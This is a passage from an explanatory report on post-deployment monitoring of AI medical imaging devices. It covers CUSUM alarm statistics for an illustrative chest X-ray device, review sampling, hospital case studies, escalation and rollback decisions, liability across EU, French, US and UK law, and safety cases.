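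In an average week at 90%, the device finds 18 patients and misses 2, so the score tends to fall by 6 and stays near zero. At 80%, it finds 16 and misses 4, and the score rises by 8. With the alarm threshold at 40, a stable device would set off a false alarm about once in three years, the same as the chart with two standard errors. A fall to 80% would set off the alarm after about 85 patients on average, or a little over four weeks. The chart would take over five weeks, even if the fall began on the first day of a period. The score is modestly faster than the chart for a sudden fall of this size, but its advantage is usually larger for a small or gradual one.

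Both methods assume that the hospital learns about every miss. If it learns about only some, it has to recalculate the expected rate and the alarm threshold, and it takes longer to detect that the device has got worse.

### Small hospitals and pooled data

A hospital with a tenth of the cases sees 2 collapsed lungs a week, so it needs 40 weeks to collect 80 patients. The three-standard-error chart would take about 92 weeks on average to detect a fall to 80%, and the CUSUM would still take about 43 weeks.

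The device would miss about 8 or 9 extra patients before the CUSUM alarm at either a small or a large hospital, because the alarm depends on the number of patients and not on time. Across ten small hospitals that each monitored alone, it would miss about 85 extra patients, whereas ten that pooled their results could detect a shared fault after 8 or 9 extra misses in total. Pooling works less well for a local fault, because the other hospitals' results dilute it. If sensitivity falls to 80% at one of the ten hospitals and stays at 90% at the others, the pooled sensitivity is 89%. IMDRF therefore suggests that devices support local monitoring and also send data to a central repository.

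ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on patient safety, announced on 3 December that the US FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference in November. He said that ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate devices over time and was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

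Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, goes further and calls the project a nationwide surveillance system. He says ECRI will recruit an advisory group of hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish interactive dashboards. These details come from a doctor's blog, not from ECRI or FDA, and Schabacker's description sounds more like the design of a system than the launch of one. On either account, US hospitals shouldn't count on national monitoring in 2027.

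Hospitals may struggle to monitor devices themselves. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions use AI without a sustainable monitoring framework. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*, the American Hospital Association told the FDA about infrastructure and resource barriers and asked it to concentrate on higher-risk devices. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 35% were unsure whether they had come across a wrong AI output in the past year.

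### How many images should clinicians review?

The example hospital can find many of the device's misses by comparing the device's output with the radiologists' reports. This comparison will not show misses that the radiologists also overlooked, so someone has to look again at images the device did not flag.

Suppose a second radiologist checks a random 100 of the 933 unflagged images each week. The device has missed 2 collapsed lungs among the 933, so she finds one about every five weeks. If the first radiologists catch 80% of the misses, she finds only about two a year that both they and the device missed.

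Random review detects a decline slowly. Over ten weeks and 1,000 extra readings, a reviewer would expect to find about 2 of the device's misses if its sensitivity were still 90%, and about 4 if it had fallen to 80%. If the hospital investigated whenever she found 5 or more, it would have about a 43% chance of detecting the fall, and about a 7% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity had not changed.

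A targeted sample finds more misses. She could choose images with suspicion scores just below the threshold, from portable machines, or from patients who later had a CT scan or a chest drain. If half of the device's misses were among the 100 unflagged images with the highest scores, she would find one every week instead of one every five weeks. But targeting depends on a guess about where the errors are. If the device began to give very low scores to collapsed lungs in patients with emphysema, she would rarely see those images. She also can't estimate the overall miss rate from a targeted sample, as she can from the random sample, where each miss stands for about nine in the full set.

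The hospital could mostly review targeted images and keep a smaller random sample to look for problems it did not expect. It should report the two results separately, because a switch from random to targeted review would otherwise look like a sudden rise in misses.

When a device acts alone, reviewing a sample of its results may be the only routine check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals can't audit disagreements between radiologists and the AI if no radiologist reads the image. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. It adds that waiting for incident reports would probably not be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

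### Repeat tests and monitoring by other AI

A hospital can also rerun a fixed set of old X-rays every month, much as a manufacturer can to catch a supplier's unannounced changes. If the device normally gives identical answers to identical images, a single changed answer reveals a problem much sooner than any statistical chart. But a fixed set doesn't reflect changes in patients or X-ray machines, so a device can pass every month while getting worse on new patients. The hospital therefore needs a second set that it refreshes with about seven weeks of recent cases, as in the silent trial.

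Another AI can narrow the search for misses. Suppose a second company's model checks the 933 unflagged images, finds one of the 2 misses and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A radiologist would then check about 48 images to find one miss, instead of about 467 in a random sample. The method fails if both models miss the same patients or if a new X-ray machine causes errors in both, so it can't replace the random sample.

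AI monitoring is more appealing for devices that write text, because experts would need a great deal of time to read it all. The FDA has given Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to develop a "jury" of language models that judges AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). If all the models in the jury make the same error, using more examinations won't remove it.

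Generative devices also need monitoring of how people use them. IMDRF suggests checking for workarounds and uses beyond the intended purpose, and sending risky requests to an overseeing AI or a person.

### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, developed itself and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Before that, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

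The number of runs a week was the simplest measure and one of the most useful. It dropped to zero for two algorithms. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, had stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the scans' text descriptions. The team ran it on request while they updated the routing rules. A change in the clinic's technical systems had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The team retired it because a suitable replacement was already in use.

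A third fault took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024, although the running average failure rate stayed below 5%. A CUSUM is designed to catch such rises, which a long average smooths out. Specialists took a median of 19 minutes to finish a case when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when it failed. Staff had reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. Only the annual review showed that most came from a new type of CT scanner, and that its large images and thin slices were the cause, rather than the scanner itself. The team excluded such scans and began work on a new model.

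In all three cases, the algorithm produced no result. They are good evidence that monitoring can detect broken connections and incompatible scans, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a device that still produces results but is wrong more often.

### A simulation at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to monitor inputs, outputs and users together. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray devices on 1,462 stored images at two NHS trusts, and each trust kept its own patient data. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company whose platform they tested.

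The input monitor marked 78 of 898 images at one trust as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. Finding these images is useful for quality control, but the count is a poor measure of drift. The team set the threshold from the same images, near the level that the most unusual tenth would exceed, so the monitor was bound to mark nearly a tenth of them.

For outputs, the team used a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. If p is the expected chance of a positive output for that patient, the score for detecting a doubling of the odds changes by:

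- ln(2 / (1 + p)) if the output is positive
- −ln(1 + p) if it is negative.

An expected positive output therefore adds less to the running total than a surprising one. It adds 0.29 for a patient whose expected chance of a positive output was 50%, and 0.64 for one whose chance was 5%. This keeps the alarm from going off merely because the hospital has begun to see older patients.

Most findings were stable, but four set off an alarm. One device reported more cases of one lung abnormality and fewer of two findings in the aorta, and the other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the four alarms may be due to chance. Nobody measured accuracy, so it is unknown whether any of these changes was an error.

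Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's output in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI did not change at one trust but rose from about 70% to over 80% at the other. The readers at the second trust were senior trainees who fitted the task around their clinical duties, while those at the first were experienced radiographers with dedicated time. The rise could be growing automation bias, or the trainees could have learned when the AI was right. As Luis and colleagues acknowledge, it is impossible to tell which without a reference standard.

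The team also lost the second trust's input and output records, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the records had gone by the time the team extracted that trust's data.

### Who gets the alarm?

An alarm needs a named recipient, a first action and a deadline. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, wants teams to set thresholds in advance and make them clinically relevant. For the example device, the hospital could use these:

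| Signal | Who gets it | First action |
|---|---|---|
| No output for two hours | On-call imaging IT | Tell radiologists that nobody should read a blank as negative |
| Fewer than 44 or more than 90 flags in a week | Imaging IT and lead radiologist | Check the inputs, software version and mix of patients within two days |
| CUSUM score of 25 | Lead radiologist | Add a targeted review of 100 images a week |
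| CUSUM score of 40, or one serious harm that staff trace to the device | Clinical safety lead | Decide the same day whether to restrict or pause it |

A stable device would reach a score of 25 by chance about twice a year, which is tolerable when the only response is extra review. A device that had fallen to 80% would reach 25 after about two and a half weeks on average, nearly two weeks before it reached 40.

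Health Data Management says a hospital should assign three separate powers before it introduces a device: to override it immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again. It suggests testing the arrangement with drills. A drill on a Saturday night would show whether the person with the power to suspend the device can be reached and knows how to do it.

### Finding the cause

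The team should first check that the alarm is real. CT results for one week may be missing, or the hospital may have changed how it records a collapsed lung. The team can then rerun the fixed set of old X-rays. If the answers match last month's, the model and its settings are probably unchanged, and the team should examine the new images next.

Suppose the device has found only 62 of 80 collapsed lungs in four weeks. The log shows which machine produced each image, so the results can be split by machine. The device found 54 of 60 on fixed X-ray machines, its usual 90%, but only 8 of 20 on portable ones. A radiographer remembers that, since an update, the portable machines have sharpened the edges in every image. Switching off the sharpening might solve the problem in an afternoon.

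Retraining the model immediately would have been slower and possibly harmful. Both *High Time for Pathology AI* and *PRIME 2.0* put finding the cause before any retraining. The cause is not always so easy to find, and FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes ongoing research on explaining changes in performance. A team that compares enough groups will also find one that looks bad by chance. In this example, chance is not a plausible explanation, because a device with 90% sensitivity would find 8 or fewer of 20 less than one time in a million.

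### When to warn, restrict, pause, roll back or retire

A warning to users is enough only if they can recognise the affected cases and have time to deal with them. "Check portable X-rays carefully" identifies the cases, but a busy radiologist may forget it by the following week, and she should already be checking them carefully. Restricting the device is more reliable when the fault has clear limits. For example, the hospital could stop sending portable X-rays to the device, label each one "not analysed", and keep using the device for images from fixed machines.

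The hospital should pause the device if the errors could cause serious harm and nobody knows which patients they affect. The case for a pause is stronger if the device acts alone, provided that clinicians can take over the work. But at a sensitivity of 80%, the example device still flags 16 collapsed lungs a week, and without it radiologists might open some of those X-rays hours later. The hospital should therefore compare patient care with the weakened device, including any tendency of radiologists to trust its blank results, to care without it.

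During a pause, the hospital can keep the device running with its output hidden, as in a silent trial. Otherwise, the hospital collects no evidence on whether a repair has worked, and the person who approves the restart must rely on the manufacturer's word. *High Time for Pathology AI* says that a changed scanner, workflow or model may need revalidation before the device goes back into use.

Rolling back to an earlier version makes sense if the trouble began with an update to the device. It would not help with the sharpened X-rays, because the old version would receive the same images and might handle them even worse. Before rolling back, the hospital should run recent images through the old version, because the hospital's equipment may have changed since it last used that version. The old version may also have faults that the update corrected.

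Retirement is the right choice when a device can't be repaired, when repair costs more than the device is worth, or when a better tool does the same job, as with the Mayo Clinic's prostate algorithm. IMDRF describes scaling a device down gradually before switching it off. This suits a planned replacement because the hospital can compare the old and new devices on the same patients for a few weeks. A device that has become dangerous has to be switched off at once, so the hospital needs a way to work without it from the first day of use.

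## Who is accountable at each checkpoint?

After a patient comes to harm, "accountable" can mean having the duty to check, the power to act, the duty to explain or the liability to pay. These often fall to different people or organisations. Suppose the example device misses a collapsed lung on a sharpened portable X-ray, and so does the radiologist. (This case and all figures for the device are illustrative.) The radiologist had the duty to check that image, but only the clinical safety lead had the power to stop portable X-rays from going to the device. The manufacturer has to explain why the device performs badly on sharpened images. The hospital has to explain the delayed diagnosis to the patient and will probably have to pay compensation.

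Accountability is weakest where someone has a duty but lacks the power to carry it out. If the radiologist notices that the device does badly on portable X-rays, she can reject its output one patient at a time, but she can't take it out of service. The table shows a workable division of responsibilities for the example device, though no country's law matches it exactly.

| Checkpoint | Duty to check | Power to act | Duty to explain | Likely to pay |
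|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, to the regulator | Manufacturer |
| Release | Manufacturer, then regulator | Either can refuse | Manufacturer, to the regulator and hospital | Manufacturer |
| Update | Manufacturer; regulator for changes outside the agreed plan | Either can refuse | Manufacturer, to the hospital | Manufacturer |
| Going live | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital, to its staff | Hospital |
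| Reading one X-ray | Clinician | Clinician, for that patient | Clinician, to the patient | Hospital or the clinician's insurer |
| Monitoring | Hospital locally; manufacturer across all sites | Hospital can pause; manufacturer can repair | Hospital, to the manufacturer; manufacturer, to the regulator | Whichever ignored the warning |
| Withdrawal | Manufacturer, with the regulator watching | Hospital can stop use; manufacturer or regulator can recall | Manufacturer, to every hospital | Manufacturer for the defect; hospital for use after the warning |

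The last column leaves out regulators because patients can rarely obtain damages from them. The clinician has the main duty in only one row, but that row is the last check before treatment, and her name is on the report no matter which earlier check failed.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, it is mainly Article 14 of the AI Act that requires manufacturers to make human checks possible. They must design a high-risk device so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. The amount of oversight required depends on the device's risk, its autonomy and the setting.

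Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a clinician to review every output, so it leaves room for a device that clears some scans on its own. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The list does not include time, though it would be hard to argue that a radiologist with ten seconds per image is being supported.

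The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which already applies, contains little about human oversight. Shojaei and colleagues sorted the duties that the MDR and the AI Act impose after a device's release into ten groups. The duty of human oversight came almost entirely from the AI Act, and the MDR's software requirements covered it only partly. The duty to report a rise in non-serious incidents came only from the MDR. If false alarms from the example device doubled without seriously harming anyone, the manufacturer might have to report the trend under the MDR, while the AI Act would govern whether radiologists could override the alarms.

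The MDR also places most of its duties on manufacturers. It requires governments to encourage health professionals to report incidents, but lets each country decide whether to make reporting mandatory.

Article 14 does not yet bind makers of medical devices. The original Act set August 2027 as the start date for AI in such products, and an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved it to August 2028. According to Khan and Saeed, the amendment also allows the European Commission, under defined conditions, to limit particular AI Act requirements where a sector's own law gives equivalent protection. It would be hard to argue that the MDR gives equivalent protection on human oversight, because it contains so little on the subject.

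Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI. Shojaei and colleagues list it among the duties for their prostate system, but it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as prioritising emergency calls. A chest X-ray device is high-risk for a different reason, which is that it is a medical device that needs outside certification, so its patients probably cannot rely on Article 86.

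### What French law adds

Article 17 of France's 2021 bioethics law already imposes a duty to explain when a health professional uses a medical device whose algorithm learned from large amounts of data. The professional must make sure the patient knows about this use and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation. Clinicians must have access to the patient data the algorithm used and to its results, and the algorithm's designers must make sure its workings can be explained to users.

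The article grew out of the debate on *garantie humaine*, but it is mostly about information. It doesn't require anyone to compare an output with a criterion, and it creates no new power to stop a device or new liability. A French radiologist using the example device could tell every patient about it, accept all 67 of its weekly flags and still comply with the article. Any obligation to check those flags would have to come from her general professional duties.

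### What US law requires, and of whom

US manufacturers must run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting their devices. Since February 2026, FDA's quality system rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. The manufacturer must validate the design, investigate complaints and deal with the causes of faults. These duties are binding, unlike FDA's draft guidance on AI devices. No general rule sets a minimum sensitivity for detecting a collapsed lung, but a manufacturer that ignored repeated complaints about missed cases could still be breaking the law.

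FDA has much less authority over the hospital. A hospital must report to FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have contributed to a death, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Reporting a malfunction that harmed nobody is voluntary. Federal law also prevents FDA from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient. FDA can have the manufacturer state in the instructions that a radiologist reads every X-ray, but it can't make the hospital give the radiologist enough time to do it. Silent trials and override logs are good practice, but FDA doesn't require hospitals to use them.

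Devices that do more of a doctor's work will make this boundary harder to draw. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors and FDA regulates devices, so an autonomous device that diagnoses and prescribes could plausibly concern both.

State law mostly governs who compensates an injured patient. FDA doesn't decide this, but a device's route to market can affect the result. Full premarket approval, which FDA uses for the highest-risk devices, protects manufacturers from many state-law claims, while the 510(k) route, which most AI devices have taken, generally does not.

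### Shared responsibility in the UK

The UK has gone furthest in proposing how to divide responsibility, but most of its proposals have yet to be carried out. Its regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent advisory commission in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), came out on 10 September and has a chapter on system-wide responsibility.

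HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between a manufacturer and a healthcare provider should set out each party's risk controls and regulatory commitments. The Commission hopes that this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. For the example device, the contract could require the hospital to tell the manufacturer before updating its X-ray machines, and the manufacturer to say within a week whether the device needs retesting. That would have given both a chance to find the sharpening problem before the Saturday in question.

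The Commission also recommends fines for manufacturers that break the law and a toolkit hospitals can use to judge whether they are ready for a device. It wants the health department to bring healthcare organisations together to make sure patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

*UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. The government promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a timetable for the whole package by spring 2027. Accepting a recommendation does not make it law, so a hospital that signs a vague contract today is not breaking any new rule.

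The biggest omission concerns who is liable to pay. Patient Safety Learning reports that some respondents to the Commission's earlier call for evidence wanted the healthcare provider that deploys a system to be liable, others wanted the manufacturer to be liable, and many wanted a structured way to share liability. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", but regretted that the report made no specific recommendation to update product liability law.

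That law is an obstacle for patients. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that X-ray equipment with built-in AI might count as a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review the definition.

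An NHS trust has a duty of care that it can't delegate, so it is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the software was defective. But if a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, the trust will argue that nobody was negligent. The patient could then have a weak claim against the trust and, if the software does not legally count as a product, an uncertain one against the manufacturer. The courts have not yet settled how these rules apply together.

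New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports the Medical Protection Society's warning that clinicians risk absorbing all the legal responsibility for a defective system. But NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, says its schemes cover care that involves AI, and it expects far more claims against the treating organisation than against developers. An NHS hospital doctor would therefore rarely pay damages personally, though they could still face a complaint or a professional investigation.

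### The dispute over generative devices

The same disagreement came up in October 2026, after FDA invited comments on its discussion paper about generative AI devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

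The argument for holding the manufacturer accountable is strong for much of the device's life. The manufacturer knows the training data and the results of failed tests, and one repair can protect patients in hundreds of hospitals. But it can't see when a hospital has altered its X-ray machines or halved the time for each reading. If the manufacturer had to pay for every bad result, hospitals would have less reason to run a silent trial or report such changes.

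The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has asked for risk-based FDA oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. In a later issue brief on liability, the AMA gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and argues that each should answer for its own part, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. This position is more moderate than "developers, not doctors" and fits the table above better.

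*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also objects to certain indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court orders the manufacturer of the example device to pay $1 million because it released a version that had failed its own test on patients with emphysema. If the hospital has signed a broad clause in the manufacturer's favour, it may have to reimburse the manufacturer, although it never saw the test. A small hospital may have little choice about signing. NHS Resolution instead advises its members to require the manufacturer to hold enough cover and to agree on a clear route for recovering money from it.

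Industry's reply focused on how FDA should measure risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model developers, and health systems, wants the agency to consider the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified the reviewer is. The Chamber says the availability of meaningful human oversight should help determine how much evidence a device needs but should not by itself determine the device's legal class.

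It is reasonable to treat a device that a specialist checks as less risky than one that acts alone, but the manufacturer would then receive credit for a check that somebody else performs. Suppose FDA accepted a version of the example device with a sensitivity of 80% because a radiologist reads every image. If she accepts every correct flag and catches 80% of the device's misses, together they find 96% of collapsed lungs. If she catches 39% of the misses, the median rate with AI in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, they find 88%, which is less than the original device finds by itself. A manufacturer that relies on the human check to justify weaker evidence should therefore have to show how often that check works.

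### The "moral crumple zone"

A human check can also protect a company without protecting patients. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and that this protects the technology and its maker. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on the operators, who had only limited control over how the automated systems behaved.

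A radiologist can be in the same position. Suppose the hospital doubles its radiologists' workloads, and tests with planted errors show that they now catch 50% of the device's misses instead of 80%. The number of collapsed lungs that both the device and the radiologist miss rises from about 21 to 52 a year. The extra 31 misses result from a manager's decision, but a radiologist's name is on each report, and nobody can tell which of the 52 they are.

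The objection is much weaker if the reviewer has enough time, information, training and authority. The hospital controls the time, and can use planted errors to find out how much reviewers need. The manufacturer holds much of the information, such as the device's weakness in patients with emphysema, and the hospital has to pass it on to the reviewer.

Training should include practice with wrong outputs. But the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial often failed to correct planted errors, so a training certificate is much weaker evidence of skill than a measured catch rate. The radiologist must also have the authority to reject an output without fear of punishment, and must be able to reach someone at any hour who can pause the device. If one of these conditions is missing, the party that could have supplied it should answer for the result. Medical Protection similarly argues that responsibility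 should sit with those best able to control or reduce the risk.

Clinicians should keep some liability, because the prospect of having to answer for a decision gives people a reason to look carefully. A radiologist who signs a report without opening the image can't fairly blame the software. But even with all four conditions met, the example department's radiologists overlook one in five of the device's misses, so a single miss is poor evidence of carelessness. Similarly, under English law, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

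A clinician could also face criticism for not using the device. Clyde & Co cite the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who doesn't use an AI that is effective at finding tumours. Clinicians may therefore have to defend a decision to follow a wrong output, reject a correct one or not use the device at all.

### How records count in a dispute

The parties will depend on written records months or years after the event. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tools and versions they were using at a given time, and the thresholds they used to monitor for drift. Clinicians should document any reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. For chatbots, Clyde & Co suggest also recording the prompt and why the clinician agreed with the answer.

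Such records can help prove causation. Under English law, a patient has to show that careful treatment would probably have prevented the harm, and "probably" means a chance above 50%. The device and the radiologist now both miss a collapsed lung in 52 patients a year. Under the old workload, radiologists would have found it in about 31 of them (60%). If a court ruled that doubling the radiologists' lists was negligent, each of the 52 could therefore argue that the workload probably caused the miss.

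If the catch rate had fallen only to 65%, there would be about 36 such patients, of whom 16, or 43%, would have been found before. The workload would have caused those 16 misses, but none of the 36 patients could show from these statistics alone that it probably caused theirs. A court would also look at the individual X-ray, and the patient would still have to prove that the delay caused harm. Clyde & Co note that courts could, in principle, use a more generous test, under which the patient would need to show that the negligence materially contributed to the damage.

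Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product. A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the device was defective.

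The court also presumes a defect if the device breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a product that lacks legally required means of logging. This will matter more once the AI Act's logging rules apply to medical devices. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

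A manufacturer that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, might have nothing to disclose when a claim arrives three years later. It is unclear whether a court would then presume a defect, so a manufacturer with a good device has a strong reason to keep its logs longer. Claims that the hospital or doctor was negligent fall under national law rather than the directive. The patient may therefore need two procedures to obtain the full log entry, one for the device's output from the manufacturer and one for the radiologist's decision from the hospital.

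A complete log can also count against the clinician. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This suggests that a correct flag in the log makes a radiologist's mistake look worse, which could push radiologists to accept doubtful flags. However, short written cases are a limited guide to real trials, and in England a judge normally decides such claims without a jury.

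Jurors seemed to judge less harshly when told about the AI's errors, more clearly in the brain bleed case than in the lung cancer case. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag from the example device should therefore want the court to know that 49 of its 67 weekly flags are false. Without that figure, a juror could easily assume that she ignored a device whose warnings are nearly always right.

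## Do logs and monitoring together show that a device is safe?

A hospital can monitor a device well and keep a complete log and still not know whether its patients are safe. Someone has to decide what "safe" means and show how the data support the claim that the device is safe. A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It consists of a claim, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

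### A short safety case

The claim should include a number, and preferably a comparison. Suppose that before the hospital bought the example device, its radiologists overlooked 5% of collapsed lungs, or 52 of the 1,040 it sees each year. The hospital now claims that at most 40 patients a year are left undiagnosed after their X-ray. (These and all other figures for the device are illustrative.)

| Step in the argument | Patients a year | Evidence |
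|---|---|---|
| The device misses 10% of collapsed lungs | 104 of 1,040 | Monitoring, with CT results and second readings |
| Radiologists catch 80% of those misses | 83 caught, 21 left | Intervention log and planted errors |
| Radiologists wrongly reject 1% of correct flags | 9 of 936 | Intervention log, with second readings of rejected flags |
| About 30 patients remain undiagnosed | 21 + 9 | Outcomes, such as later scans and return visits |

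An estimate of 30 is below the limit of 40, but the hospital also has to allow for chance. After ten weeks, it has only 40 planted errors to estimate the catch rate from, and the total could plausibly be from 16 to 43. After 50 weeks, it has 200 planted errors, and the range narrows to about 23 to 37. The hospital could therefore make the claim after 50 weeks, but not after ten.

The second step is the weakest, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If radiologists catch only 60% of the real misses, about 51 patients a year remain undiagnosed, and the device provides almost no benefit. The hospital therefore needs to measure patient outcomes as a separate check on the arithmetic.

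### What each source misses

Monitoring counts the device's 104 misses but doesn't show what happened to those patients. The count would still be 104 if the radiologists' catch rate fell to 50% and 52 of the misses went undetected. The log records the 83 misses that radiologists caught, but the 21 they also missed look the same in it as cases where a radiologist correctly accepted a blank result.

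Patient outcomes can stay the same while a department becomes much more dependent on the device and less protected against its faults. Suppose an update raises the device's sensitivity to 95%, and radiologists come to trust it so much that their catch rate falls to 60%. The device now misses 52 collapsed lungs a year and radiologists overlook 40% of those, or 21, the same number as before the update. But if a new X-ray machine later cuts the sensitivity to 80%, about 83 misses a year will go undetected, compared with 42 at the old catch rate.

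The sources can also disagree. Suppose that half of the undiagnosed patients return or have another scan within a month, so the hospital expects to find about 15 late diagnoses a year. If it finds 28, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance would produce that many only about once in 600 years. The device's sensitivity and the catch rate might both be correct, and the cause might be something the safety case doesn't cover. For example, radiologists may have confirmed 13 of the flags in the evening, but the ward did not read the reports until morning. Monitoring and the log would record all 13 as successes. The safety case also needs to show, with separate evidence, that someone acts on each report in time.

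When monitoring suggests a problem, such as through a control chart alarm, the hospital should usually trust it even if outcomes look good that month. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the expected number of late diagnoses would rise only from about 1.3 to 2.1 a month, and about one month in eight would still have none.

### A working model in England

England's health service already uses safety cases for health software. Its standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Under the 2018 versions, each party appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keeps a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The hazard log lists what could go wrong, how severe and likely each hazard is, and what reduces the risk.

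This division suits AI devices because the manufacturer and the hospital each have information the other lacks. The manufacturer of the example device could report that it performs worse in patients with emphysema, and the hospital could add that its night shift has one radiologist instead of three. A hospital outside England could adopt the same arrangement without waiting for a law.

The standards prescribe a process, not a level of performance, so the quality of the safety case depends on the people who write it. A team could rate "radiologist overlooks a miss" as very unlikely because nobody remembers it happening, even though it happens about 21 times a year with the example device. The team should have to name the measurement behind each likelihood rating, or write that it has none.

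### What a year without reported harm proves

Suppose the hospital uses the device on 52,000 X-rays in a year and nobody reports any harm. If the true chance of harm per X-ray is p, and the X-rays are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

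p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a year with no reports of harm across 52,000 X-rays rules out, with 95% confidence, a harm rate above 3 / 52,000, or about 1 in 17,000. At that volume, the limit is about 3 harmed patients a year.

That holds only if staff report every harm. If they report one in ten, the bound applies to p / 10, the chance of a reported harm, so p could be as high as 30 / 52,000, or about 1 in 1,700. That is 30 patients a year, the same number that the safety case expects to remain undiagnosed. If 10 of those 30 came to harm, and each harm had a one-in-ten chance of being reported, the hospital would have about a 35% chance of receiving no reports that year.

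Using all 52,000 X-rays as the denominator also makes the device look safer, because a missed collapsed lung can harm only a patient who has one, and just 1,040 of the X-rays show the condition. For those patients, the bound is about 1 in 350 with full reporting and 1 in 35 if staff report one harm in ten. An update weakens the evidence further, because a version that has been in use for six months has analyzed only half as many X-rays.

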